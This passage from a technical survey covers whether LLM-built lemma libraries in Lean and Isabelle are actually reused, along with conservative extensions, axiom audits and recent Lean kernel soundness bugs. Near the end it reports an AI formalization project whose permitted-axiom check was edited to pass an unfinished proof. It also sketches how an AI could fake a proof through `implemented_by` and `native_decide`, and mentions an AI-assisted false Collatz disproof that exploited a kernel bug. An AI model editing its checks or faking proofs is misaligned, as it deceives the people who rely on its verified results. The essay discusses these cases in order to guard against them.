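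Liu and colleagues went looking for lemmas that Mathlib lacks. They call their targets folklore lemmas, meaning facts that mathematicians use without comment but that a formal library may not contain. They gave GPT-5.1 one Mathlib file at a time, 109 in all, and told it to write at least 100 missing lemmas for each, without proofs. A series of filters then reduced the results:

- GPT-5.1 proposed 9,148 statements.
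- The same model judged whether each was mathematically correct, ignoring errors of syntax, and kept 6,150.
- It then repaired the syntax, using Lean's error messages, until 4,317 were well formed.
- Liu and colleagues removed 289 as trivial because `aesop`, a general-purpose Lean tactic, proved them at once. This left 4,028.
- Seven models tried to prove the rest and between them proved 1,506. A separate screen rejected any proof that contained `sorry` or declared an axiom.

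The model was not a reliable judge. Liu and colleagues examined 53 statements that it had rejected and found that 46% were valid. Experts worked on 138 of the statements that no model could prove. They proved 107, and most of the others lacked a hypothesis, such as that some set is not empty. The repair step may also change a statement's meaning, and Lean would not detect this because it checks only that the repaired statement is well formed.

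Liu and colleagues then chose six proved lemmas, tidied the names and proofs by hand, and submitted them to Mathlib. Reviewers accepted three and rejected one as redundant, and the other two went no further. One of the accepted lemmas states that two random variables that are equal almost everywhere have the same central moments, the kind of fact people forget to write down. The result is encouraging, but it is not much evidence about the other 1,500 lemmas, since a person selected and polished these six. Liu and colleagues have also not tested whether the collection helps a prover with anything else.

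### What the entry checks let through

LEGO-Prover, DreamProver and MathlibLemma all produce lemma collections that are meant to last, and all three require a formal proof before adding a lemma. Their other entry requirements have little in common.

| | Copies | Usefulness | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO-Prover | compares the text of the evolver's lemmas with the library | no check | prompts allow them, but the library stores lemmas |
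| DreamProver | compares the structure with the library | lemma must resemble a theorem from the waking phase; little-used lemmas go later | prompts forbid them |
| MathlibLemma | rejects names already in use, but does not search Mathlib for equivalent statements | removes what `aesop` can prove | prompts ask only for lemmas |

LEGO-Prover has the loosest checks on what enters its library. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of its lemmas are trivial or already in Isabelle's library, and one of their illustrations shows how this happens. Problem 6 of the 1988 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that if ab + 1 divides a² + b², the quotient is a perfect square. LEGO-Prover's helper lemma assumes that a² + b² = k(ab + 1) and concludes that k is a² + b² divided by ab + 1. This is true, but it only restates what division means and does not help with the hard part of the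 problem. The evolver then replaced the 1 with a variable x and added the assumption that x is a multiple of a, which the conclusion does not need. Neither a proof check nor a text comparison would reject either lemma.

DreamProver's filters are stricter, but the lemmas Zhang and colleagues print as representative still include some odd ones. One states that if two finite sets are equal, so are their complements. Another is Pascal's rule for binomial coefficients, which Mathlib already has. The system compares new lemmas only with its own library, so it would not detect this duplication. Such duplicates may still be useful. Liu and colleagues observed that GPT-5.1's main weakness was citing nonexistent lemmas, and a short list of real ones in the prompt could well prevent that.

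Some of DreamProver's lemmas are less general than they could be because it prompts the model to keep the same types and number of variables as the source theorems. The library therefore has a rearrangement inequality for exactly four pairs of numbers, although the inequality holds for any number of pairs. A lemma this specific may be what a prover needs for olympiad problems, but a Mathlib reviewer would ask for the general version.

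One printed lemma appears to be false. It is meant to state Dirichlet's theorem, that infinitely many primes leave remainder a on division by n when a and n have no common factor, but it does not require n to be nonzero. In Lean, two numbers are congruent modulo 0 only if they are equal, so with a = 1 and n = 0 the lemma would give infinitely many primes equal to 1. Lean cannot have accepted a complete proof of that statement. Either the printed list omits a condition or the check failed at some point, and we cannot tell which because the list has a placeholder in place of each proof. The example proof that uses this lemma takes n = 10, where the theorem is true. But DreamProver's prompts present stored lemmas as proven facts to use without proof, so a false one would act as a false axiom unless a later check caught it.

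The ban on definitions also has a drawback. One of DreamProver's geometry lemmas involves ten points, four lines and a circle, and has ten hypotheses. Its name, `power_property_of_orthic_related_line`, gives only a vague idea of what it states. A person who often needed this configuration would probably write a definition for it and prove a few basic facts about it, but DreamProver has to write out all the hypotheses each time.

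## Whether the stored lemmas are reused

A lemma can pass every entry check and still never help prove anything. Inventing, proving and retrieving a lemma all take computing time. As with named expressions in compressed programs, this is normally worthwhile only when several proofs use the lemma. A lemma used in only one proof is just a step of that proof stored separately.

### What counts as reuse

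Suppose a library contains the lemma x² + y² ≥ 2xy, and the lemma appears in a model's prompt for a new problem. If the finished proof contains the lemma word for word or cites it by name, that is direct reuse. If the proof contains an edited copy, such as a version for three variables with a similar proof, that is soft reuse. If the proof contains no trace of the lemma, the lemma served at most as an example of how to write such proofs.

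Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, count a lemma as used if it appears in one solution and as reused if it appears in at least two. They also explain why a higher success rate doesn't show that lemmas were reused. A strong model can prove everything from first principles even if its library is useless, and a weak model may not benefit from an excellent library. Systems with libraries also tend to call the language model more often, and the extra attempts alone raise the success rate.

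### The logs of LEGO-Prover and TroVE

LEGO-Prover's developers released logs of the final, successful attempt at each problem the system solved. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched these logs, which cover 495 solutions from four runs. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them, about 6%, were in the prompts for these attempts. Exactly one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. When they searched for names alone, they found six lemmas that each appeared in two solutions and none that appeared in three.

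Wang and colleagues had reported that retrieved lemmas helped in 24% of the proofs they read. The two findings are compatible, because a lemma can help in one proof and never be used again.

The library might still help in two other ways that the logs don't rule out. Lemmas might serve as examples, or the evolver, which revises stored lemmas in LEGO-Prover, might reuse them to make better ones. To test for any kind of reuse, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem its own library, so that nothing learned on one problem could be used on another. They ran this version and the normal one twice each on 12 random problems, with 50 attempts per problem. The version without sharing solved only one problem fewer. In the problems that only the normal version solved, the retrieved lemmas that could have helped were trivial, such as a² ≥ 0.

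Twelve problems is a very small test, and it gives a shared library fewer opportunities to help. Still, the test suggested another explanation for LEGO-Prover's results. The evolver also retries lemmas from failed proofs, which gives the system extra chances at the same problem. Those extra chances would help even if no lemma were ever reused on a different problem.

The other system they examined, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer mathematical word problems and saves helper functions in a library. It produces 15 programs per question, five of which must use a function from the library, and takes a majority vote on the answer. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and it ended up with 15 learned functions. Correct solutions reused two of them, a perfect-square test once and a primality test twice.

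They then stopped TroVE from using its library but kept the 15 programs per question. This version did better in three of the four subjects tested, and the improvement was statistically significant in two. They suspect that MATH questions are too varied to share functions beyond those already in Python's standard libraries. If so, the result reflects the benchmark more than what such systems could learn elsewhere.

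### Soft reuse and equal budgets

DreamProver's developers cite *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), which re-examined LEGO-Prover. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) extended that work to more models and systems in *Is This LLM Library Learning?* They ran LEGO-Prover three times with each of five models, on all or part of the miniF2F test set, and counted the retrieved lemmas that appeared in successful attempts.

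| Model | Solutions | Lemmas in their prompts | In at least one solution (verbatim / by name) | In two or more (verbatim / by name) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 121 | 2 / 9 | 0 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 20 | 75 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22 | 83 | 5 / 54 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 189 | 583 | 13 / 47 | 0 / 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 212 | 721 | 56 / 231 | 1 / 3 |

So the models used the lemmas, sometimes heavily, but almost never used the same lemma twice. Even the single case for GPT-4o-mini is doubtful. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues read that proof, they found the lemma's name in a faulty step, which LEGO-Prover's automatic repairs had replaced before Isabelle accepted the proof.

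To measure soft reuse, they scored how much of a lemma appears in a proof. They found the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side, and divided its length by the length of the lemma. If seven of a lemma's ten tokens appear in the proof in order, the score is 0.7. Extra material in the proof doesn't lower the score, since a proof normally contains more than one lemma.

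One lemma that scored 0.96 states that the product of 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k) over all k below n equals 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n). The model copied it almost exactly into a proof, but it's hard to imagine a second problem that needs it. More generally, at a threshold of 0.7, almost no solved problem shared a lemma with another. At the threshold where this sharing disappeared completely, 30–40% of solved problems still made soft use of some lemma.

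The score would miss a lemma that a model had heavily paraphrased, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also used embeddings to compare meanings. They found that a lemma was typically much closer to one proof than to any other. This is partly because of how the search for relevant lemmas worked. For some problems, the search returned no lemma that it also returned for another problem, so reuse was impossible.

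The original evaluation gave LEGO-Prover the same number of attempts per problem as its main competitor, Draft-Sketch-Prove, which translates an informal proof directly into Isabelle and has no library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt costs 6 to 14 times as much, largely because the evolver runs alongside the prover. The table shows the share of problems each system solved, with two results for LEGO-Prover: one with all its attempts, and one with fewer attempts so that its cost matches Draft-Sketch-Prove's.

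| Model | LEGO-Prover, full cost | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 23.1% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 27.8% | 19.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.8% | 35.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 8.2% | 15.7% |

At equal cost, LEGO-Prover has a clear lead only with Llama. Cutting its attempts could be unfair, since a library may need time to grow, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts instead. It generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover, again except with Llama, where the larger budget closed more than half of the gap. (With o3-mini they ran out of money before the budgets were equal.)

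The Llama result allowed a much better version of the 2024 experiment. On the full test half, over three runs, LEGO-Prover solved 30.9% of the problems with a separate library for each problem and 29.0% with the shared library. The difference is within the noise, so reuse across problems doesn't explain LEGO-Prover's advantage with Llama.

A system can also reuse what it has stored without benefiting from it. AgentOptimizer, a third system in the study, learns Python functions from training problems. With GPT-4o on MATH geometry, it used them 44 times across 154 correct solutions. The most used function was called `solve_math_problem_fixed`, a name that suggests little specific mathematical content. AgentOptimizer scored 64.2% for $11.22, while the same model with a plain Python interpreter scored 66.3% for $1.28.

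TroVE reused its functions thousands of times on questions about tables, but plain prompting with the same number of samples scored higher on one of these table benchmarks with both models tested. On MATH, TroVE beat plain prompting in four of seven subjects with one model and in one of seven with the other. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) also concludes that more sampling can sometimes match or outperform a learned toolbox.

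These models are far weaker than current ones, and the experiments cover only three systems, so the results don't rule out that language models can build a useful library. They do show that a success rate is poor evidence of a useful library without a count of reuse and a comparison at equal compute.

### Libraries with measurable reuse

DreamProver is the obvious test of whether a better design fixes the problem. Xujie Si worked on both DreamProver and the critical studies. The system learned lemmas from training problems, and Zhang and colleagues then counted how often proofs of unseen test problems used them. In inequalities, 71 of 104 proofs used at least one learned lemma, and 35 of the 41 lemmas were used. In number theory, the figures were 29 of 37 proofs and 29 of 75 lemmas, and in combinatorics they were 18 of 26 proofs and 19 of 39 lemmas. Altogether, 71% of the proofs used the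 library, and 54% of the lemmas were used.

These results are very different from LEGO-Prover's, especially in inequalities, where the 35 lemmas were used 93 times in total. In number theory, 29 lemmas were used 37 times, so at least 21 of them were used only once in the test. Even a single use is reuse, because each lemma came from other problems, but the model might have found the proof without it.

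The counts answer the criticism about behaviour, but the criticism about computation is harder to settle. LEGO-Prover's evolver worked on the test problems themselves, so its extra computation amounted to extra attempts at them. DreamProver learns from separate problems, so the computation it spends on learning can help with the test only through the library. The drop from 104 inequalities proved to 55 without the library is therefore good evidence that the lemmas themselves help.

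But DreamProver used many tokens on learning, and the version without a library was not given the same number to use on further attempts. A fully fair test would include them. The version without a library would probably still solve fewer problems, given the gap of 49, but this comparison can't confirm that.

In *ProofEvolve*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) used tighter controls to study lemmas given to a model as examples. The model first built a library by proving 5,546 competition-style theorems. It then had one attempt at each of 744 others, with eight theorems from the library and their proofs in the prompt. Language-model judges had already removed 256 test theorems that were too similar to library entries. The new proofs could not cite the library, because its entries were never loaded into Lean.

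The model solved 53.4% of the theorems with relevant examples, 49.5% with none and 49.6% with eight random ones, which controlled for the longer prompt. So stored proofs can help a little even when no new proof cites them. In one case, a retrieved proof about numbers between 0 and 1 used the fact that (x − 1/2)² is never negative, and the new proof used the same fact to bound a much more complicated expression.

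Ye and colleagues also report that, over three runs, the model succeeded 351 times with the relevant examples where it had failed without them, and that 91.7% of these proofs copied none of the examples in full. They conclude that the library supplies reusable structure. They read too much into the 351 successes, many of which were probably luck. The net gain of 3.9 percentage points is only about 87 successes over three runs, so the model must also have failed about 264 times with the examples where it had succeeded without them.

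A separate experiment used families of artificial theorems in which later ones depend on earlier ones. The full system solved 19.8% of these with a growing library and 7.3% when the library was emptied before each theorem. A library clearly helps when problems are designed to need one. The experiment doesn't measure how often real problems need one, but there is some evidence from software verification, where programs often share parts. *VeriBase* (2026) reports that 173 of 661 successful solutions cited a stored theorem by its full name, a count that misses less explicit uses. In one example, theorems about the largest element of a list were first proved for a problem about a waiting room and later helped solve one about overlapping intervals.

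### Comparing whole libraries

Human-written libraries also contain many unused lemmas. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 109,088 of 243,725 theorems in a February 2026 snapshot, or 44.8%, had no citations inside the library. The median theorem had one citation. Some of the uncited theorems are final results, meant for people who build on Mathlib elsewhere. Others are copies that Mathlib generates automatically, such as a theorem about addition made from one about multiplication. A count of unused lemmas therefore means little without a human-written library for comparison.

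In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) compared four AI-written libraries and two human-written ones with Mathlib. The human-written ones were CSLib, for computer science, and PhysLib, for physics. They call a library human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it. The largest AI-written library, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib.

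One of their measures is the number of inline claims, which are facts proved inside a longer proof. This example uses the Zib lemma from earlier:

```lean
theorem zib_add_three {a b c : Nat} (ha : Zib a) (hb : Zib b)
    (hc : Zib c) : Zib (a + b + c) := by
  have hab : Zib (a + b) := zib_add ha hb
  exact zib_add hab hc
```

The line that starts with `have` proves an inline claim, `hab`, which no other theorem can cite. That does no harm here, because anyone can get the same fact from `zib_add`. But when an inline claim is hard to prove, anyone who needs it in another proof has to prove it again.

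The table also shows how much of each library's text is in declarations (theorems, definitions and the like) that exactly one other declaration uses. Other files can't use private declarations. Instances are type-class instances, which also let general theorems apply automatically to a new kind of object.

| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text used once | Private | Instances |
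|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| CSLib | people | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| PhysLib | people | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% | 2.7% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% | 3.2% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% | 0.8% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% | 1.2% |

Every AI-written library falls outside the range of the human-written ones on inline claims, private declarations and instances, but the most direct measure of reuse separates the two groups less well. FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti have no more text used once than PhysLib does, and 34% and 35% of their theorems are used exactly once, compared with 37% in CSLib and 39% in PhysLib. Only CSLib Frontier and Atlas stand out. Asher and Pellegrino describe chains of lemmas in these two libraries in which each lemma serves only the next. These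 chains split long proofs into steps without creating parts that other proofs could share.

A library built to prove particular theorems may need a different structure from a reference library. To check this, Asher and Pellegrino measured Mathlib's Archive and Counterexamples, where the Mathlib community keeps one-off proofs. These have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, as many as Tau Ceti, so a library's purpose could explain much of the difference in proof structure. But only 3.3% of their declarations are private and 6.4% are instances, in line with the human-written libraries. Even when people write one-off proofs, they leave their results open for others to use, which the AI systems often did not do.

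In every library, theorems that are used elsewhere have more inline claims on average than theorems that aren't. In Atlas, the averages are 3.47 and 2.17. If inline claims came mainly from one-off final theorems, the pattern should be reversed, so purpose is unlikely to be the whole explanation for them either.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The results depend heavily on subject, since inline claims vary by a factor of 17 between areas of Mathlib. Mathlib has also had years of reorganisation that the younger libraries have not. The comparison treats FormalFrontier's 44 libraries as one, and the counts leave out uses across library boundaries, such as CSLib Frontier's uses of CSLib. A trivial `have` counts as much as a difficult one. Asher and Pellegrino chose their measures from several dozen candidates because they illustrated the differences best, and they have not yet tested whether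 reorganising a library moves its numbers in the expected direction.

With only six libraries besides Mathlib, we can't say how much of the gap comes from AI authorship. But Atlas, with 1.8 million lines, clearly shows that a large store of verified lemmas need not work as a library, as LEGO-Prover did with 20,000 lemmas. More than a third of Atlas's declarations can't be used in any other file, however useful they might be there.

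## Conservative extensions: why a proper definition proves nothing new

A badly organised library can still be logically safe. Much of Atlas is hard to reuse, but if its definitions are proper and its lemmas have complete proofs, adding all of it to Mathlib would not make any new statement in Mathlib's own vocabulary provable. This is because any proof that used Atlas's definitions and lemmas could, in principle, be rewritten without them.

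### Two demands on a definition

Suppose we have a language L with rules for proving things in it, and we define a new term, which gives us a larger language L⁺. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) sets out two requirements:

- Eliminability: for every formula of L⁺, there is a formula of L that L⁺ proves equivalent to it.
- Conservativeness: if a formula of L is provable in L⁺, it is provable in L.

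For Zib, eliminability means that we can always say the same thing without the word. "7 is not Zib" becomes "there is no k with 7 = k + k". Conservativeness means that Zib doesn't let us prove anything about numbers that we couldn't prove without it. Logicians often credit both criteria to Stanisław Leśniewski, but the encyclopedia's *Notes to Definitions* traces them further back. Frege applied both in 1879, and the idea of eliminability appears in Pascal and, as early as the third century, in Porphyry.

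A term can meet one requirement and fail the other. If we add a predicate P and say nothing about it, we can't prove anything new about numbers, but we can't eliminate P either. If we add the earlier axiom that every number is Zib, we can still eliminate the word, but we can prove new and false statements about numbers.

The encyclopedia also gives an example of a bad definition: x is G when x > y and x < 10. Because y appears only on the right, the definition leads to a contradiction, making 5 a G when y = 0 but not when y = 7. The usual remedy is to require a normal form, in which the right-hand side contains neither the new term nor any free variable missing from the left. For a new function, we must also prove that each input has exactly one value. Without that proof, someone could define half(n) as the number k with k + k = n and conclude that half(1) + half(1) = 1, which is impossible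 in whole numbers.

### Conservative and consistent

A theory is a vocabulary together with everything provable from some axioms. Let T be a theory, and let T⁺ be a theory that adds vocabulary to T and proves everything T proves. T⁺ is a conservative extension of T if T proves every statement in T's vocabulary that T⁺ proves. A theory is consistent if it does not prove `False`.

A conservative extension of a consistent theory is always consistent. `False` belongs to the old vocabulary, so if T⁺ proved it, T would too. But a consistent extension need not be conservative. For example, the group axioms describe an operation, like addition, with an identity element and inverses. We can extend them with a new name c and the axiom that c is not the identity. The extension is consistent because the integers under addition satisfy it with c = 1. But it proves that there are at least two elements,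 which the group axioms alone do not prove, since a group can have just one.

Conservativity is also relative to the starting theory T. If T is inconsistent, it already proves everything, so every extension of it is conservative. An AI-written library that is conservative over Mathlib therefore adds no new risk, but the risk in Lean's logic and axioms remains.

### Taking Zib out of a proof

The proof that Zib is conservative shows how to remove it from other proofs. Let T be Lean with Mathlib, and let T⁺ be T with Zib added. Suppose T⁺ proves a statement A that does not mention Zib.

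1. Wherever the proof cites a lemma about Zib, such as `zib_add`, put in the lemma's own proof.
2. Replace every `Zib t` with `∃ k, t = k + k`.
3. Some steps may have done nothing except exchange `Zib t` for its definition. They now have the same formula before and after, so delete them.
4. Keep all other steps. They are still valid, because a rule such as "from P and Q, infer P" works for any P, and nothing in the rules treats Zib specially.

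A stays unchanged because Zib does not occur in it, so the result is a proof of A in T. Lean's kernel treats `Zib t` and its unfolded form as the same expression when it compares types, so there is often nothing to delete in step 3.

Here is the theorem `three_doubles` after this treatment. Its original proof cited `zib_add` twice. Inserting the lemma's proof gives two calls to `omega`, which we can then merge into one:

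```lean
theorem three_doubles (a b c : Nat) :
    ∃ k, (a + a) + (b + b) + (c + c) = k + k :=
  ⟨(a + b) + c, by omega⟩
```

A proved lemma is conservative for the even simpler reason that we can insert its proof wherever another proof cites it, as with REFACTOR's extracted theorems. We can't do this with an axiom, because it has no proof to insert.

For a whole library, we repeat the process, starting with the newest entry. Removing a definition can bring back older ones, since its right-hand side may use them, but never newer ones. The process therefore ends, as long as no definition depends on itself, even indirectly. Most of the rules that proof assistants impose on definitions exist to guarantee this.

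### The rules in higher-order logic and Isabelle

Higher-order logic is the basis of the proof assistant HOL and its relatives, including Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used form of Isabelle. Users can extend the logic in two main ways.

A constant definition has the form c = t, where c is a new name and t is an expression without free variables. Any type variable in t must also appear in the type of c, because otherwise the definition can lead to a contradiction. For example, suppose we define a truth value c as "all elements of type α are equal", where α can stand for any type. Then c is true if we take α to be a type with only one element, but false if we take α to be the type of truth values. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) notes that constant definitions in an early version of HOL could introduce inconsistencies.

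A type definition creates a new type from the elements of an existing type that have some property. Every type in the logic must be nonempty, so the user must first prove that at least one element has the property.

Isabelle also allows overloading, which means that one constant can have different definitions at different types, as + does for numbers and matrices. A user can therefore declare a constant, use it elsewhere and define it later. This makes circular definitions harder to detect. In 2006 Steven Obua found that Isabelle accepted overloaded definitions that led to contradictions. Several years later, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found that the checks still missed circles that ran through a type. In outline, their example is:

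```text
declare  c, a truth value
type     T = { True, c }
define   c = "not all elements of T are equal"
```

Each line looks acceptable. T has at least one element, namely `True`, and the definition of c has no stray variables. But c has to be either true or false:

- If c is true, then T contains only `True`. All its elements are equal, so by its definition c is false.
- If c is false, then T contains both `True` and `False`. Its elements are not all equal, so by its definition c is true.

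Either way we have a contradiction, and Isabelle can prove anything from a contradiction. The definitions of c and T refer to each other, so there is no order in which to unfold them. An AI system that writes many overloaded definitions and types could produce such a circle by accident.

Kunčar and Popescu extended the checks to follow dependencies through types as well as constants. They proved that any theory that passes the extended checks is consistent, provided it adds only overloaded constants and types to the standard axioms. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) gives a computer-checked version of the consistency proof, which required a few corrections to the original construction.

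Conservativity needed separate work because the usual definition doesn't quite fit a system like this. Once a user has declared c, it is part of the vocabulary. If the user later defines c as `True`, the statement "c" becomes a new theorem in the old vocabulary. *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2021) handles this by considering the symbols that do not depend on the new definition, which can keep their earlier interpretation.

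### The rules in Lean and Metamath

Lean's kernel adds declarations one at a time. When it checks a definition, every name on the right-hand side must already be in its record, and the name being defined is not there yet. Without this rule, someone could write:

```lean
def Liar : Prop := ¬ Liar
```

This would make `Liar` equivalent to its own negation. But circular definitions are not always harmful. The encyclopedia gives an example in which 0 is G if either 0 or 1 is G, 1 is G if neither is, and no other number is G. Only the property of being 0 fits, so the definition is legitimate even though it mentions G on both sides. Telling harmless circular definitions from harmful ones takes a proof, and it is simpler for a kernel to reject them all.

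Lean can define functions that call themselves without breaking the rule. We define powers, for instance, by m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ · m. Lean's elaborator translates these equations into an expression that uses a recursor, a built-in operation for working through a data type step by step, so the kernel receives an ordinary, non-circular definition. Lean does allow circular definitions in programs that the writer marks as unsafe, but theorems can't depend on these. When Aksenov and colleagues mapped the references between Mathlib entries, they found only about 60 pairs that depend on each other, all involving unsafe recursion.

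The type-variable problem does not arise in Lean either. A definition must take any type variable it depends on as an argument, so "all elements of α are equal" defines a function of α rather than a single truth value.

New data types are harder to deal with, because they are not abbreviations. When a user declares one, the kernel adds the type, the constructors that build its elements, and a recursor with rules for computing. Unfolding can't remove any of these, so the argument for Zib doesn't apply to them. There has to be a rule about which data types the kernel allows, as this example shows:

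```lean
inductive Bad where
  | mk (f : Bad → False)
```

To build an element of `Bad`, we need a function that turns any element of `Bad` into a proof of `False`. We can define one that takes an element b, extracts the function b contains, and applies that function to b. The result is a proof of `False`, so we can use this function to build an element of `Bad`. Lean rejects the declaration because `Bad` occurs to the left of an arrow in its own constructor.

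In Metamath's main library, a definition is a statement that the verifier accepts without proof, like an axiom, and only a naming convention marks it as a definition. The verifier would accept even a contradictory definition such as "n is Zib if and only if n is not Zib". The library's maintainers therefore run a separate program that checks, among other things, that each definition introduces one new symbol and does not use it on the right-hand side. A few basic definitions, including the one for "if and only if" itself, don't have the required form, and people have to justify them by hand. Anyone who adds machine-written definitions to a Metamath library needs to run this program as well as the verifier.

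### From "the kernel accepted it" to "it is conservative"

It is tempting to conclude that a library must be conservative over Mathlib if it passed Lean's kernel. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The library adds no axioms to those that Mathlib already uses.
2. Apart from axioms, Lean's rules allow only conservative additions.
3. The kernel enforces the rules correctly, and it checked everything in the library.
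4. Therefore, the library is conservative over Mathlib.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but each premise needs evidence from outside the kernel. The kernel accepts any well-formed axiom, so its approval doesn't show that none were added. Nor does it show that Lean's rules are sound or that the kernel's own code is correct.

### Has the library added axioms?

The `#print axioms` command is the usual way to check which axioms a theorem depends on. For an ordinary theorem, it should list at most Lean's three standard axioms. These are not conservative over Lean's bare logic, because together they imply that every statement is either true or false, which the bare logic does not prove. But Mathlib already assumes them, so they add nothing to it.

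The command is not completely reliable. In a May 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute advised against building a proof-checking tool on it, because its code belongs to the user interface and could have bugs. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), a report on a large verification project, describes one such bug, which can make the command miss axioms that a theorem depends on through an imported data type. The project instead uses its own script, which follows the dependencies of every declaration in the library and fails if it finds a fourth axiom.

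Some axioms come from `native_decide`, a tactic for large calculations. It compiles a yes-or-no test, runs it as an ordinary program and records the answer as an axiom. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) reports that its main theorem depends on 1,215 of these axioms as well as the standard three. Such an axiom is conservative if the program's answer is right, because the kernel could in principle do the same calculation. A wrong answer may make the axiom false.

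So anyone who relies on the theorem must also trust the compiler. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns that compiler bugs and the `implemented_by` attribute, which tells Lean to run code other than the definition's own, have already led to proofs of `False`. An AI system could write a correct test for Zib, use the attribute to attach a program that always returns yes, and then "prove" with `native_decide` that 3 is Zib. The definition would look fine to a reader, and the kernel would never check the program. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) describes a proof that relies on 25 compiled tests, and a script confirms that none of them uses `implemented_by`.

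`native_decide` is attractive because it is fast. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports that its compiled tests ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than the kernel would have, but that the computation still took about 478,000 processor-hours. Rechecking the proof with another kernel would leave out these calculations. The paper therefore describes a second proof, in which the kernel evaluates every check itself.

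An axiom list also can't show an assumption that is part of the theorem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) gives an example from an AI formalization project. One contribution relied on an unproved claim, which an automated tracker flagged because of its `sorry`, and the project withdrew the contribution. A later version made the claim a hypothesis, so the theorem had the form "if the claim holds, then ..." and its axiom list was clean. Adding this theorem is still conservative because the conditional statement is proved, but it is weaker than the theorem people wanted.

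The same project had an automatic check that compared the axioms used by important theorems with a list of permitted ones. The list was once changed to let an unfinished proof through. An audit caught the change after 14 minutes, and the project restored the list and proved the missing lemma. Such a check is only useful if the system that writes the proofs can't edit it.

### Are Lean's rules sound?

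The unfolding argument covers ordinary definitions and lemmas. For new data types, the evidence comes from models, which interpret everything in Lean's logic as an object in set theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) builds on a model by Mario Carneiro, who first reduced Lean's many possible data types to one general kind plus a handful of simple constructions. The paper shows that any statement of arithmetic provable in Lean is also provable in ZFC, the standard set theory, with enough inaccessible cardinals added. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist, and the number needed depends on the statement.

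So if Lean's rules allowed some combination of data types to prove a false statement about whole numbers, this extended set theory would prove it too. That would be a major upset for mathematics, not just a problem for Lean. The result assumes more than ordinary set theory, but some such assumption is unavoidable. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) considers a type theory like Lean's and proves that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, cannot establish that type theory's consistency unless ZF is itself inconsistent.

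I would not worry much about this premise. Few mathematicians expect these cardinals to cause a contradiction, and the known ways to prove `False` in Lean without a false axiom have all come from software bugs.

### Is the kernel's code correct?

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025) uses "soundness bug" to mean a mistake in the kernel that makes it possible to prove `False`. Proving `False` from contradictory axioms is not a soundness bug, because the kernel has worked correctly.

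People found the five faults in this table in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference describes them in *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), its notice for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) and its notes for *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). The last fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while the kernel runs.

| Fixed | Fault | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | certain definitions could contain stray variables | did not affect comparator |
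| 28 July | the kernel did not check some arguments of nested data types | affected comparator and lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 21 August | the kernel accepted some ill-formed expressions when checking whether something is a statement | nanoda accepted the false proof; lean4lean probably would not |
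| 21 August | a counter could overflow and corrupt memory | did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime |

The notes for *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, list three more soundness bugs, bringing the total to eight in a month. One of the three could also let a false proof past comparator, unless the user ran an external checker such as nanoda as well.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, de Moura recounts that the bug of 28 July became public when Kumar, who discovered it, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The disproof contained no `sorry`. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after he reported it. The bug concerned data types with a parameter that appears in none of their constructors. The kernel builds an auxiliary type in which such a parameter disappears,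 so it never checked what the user had supplied for that parameter.

The comparison bug is more subtle. When the kernel compares two expressions, a yes is always right, but it sometimes gives up and returns no for expressions that are equal. For example, it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and returned yes for any two members of a group. Those results were all correct, but the same comparison could now return no at first and yes later. An attacker could make this happen while the kernel was building a data type's recursor, so that the recursor's type and its computation rule did not match, and then derive `False` from the mismatch.

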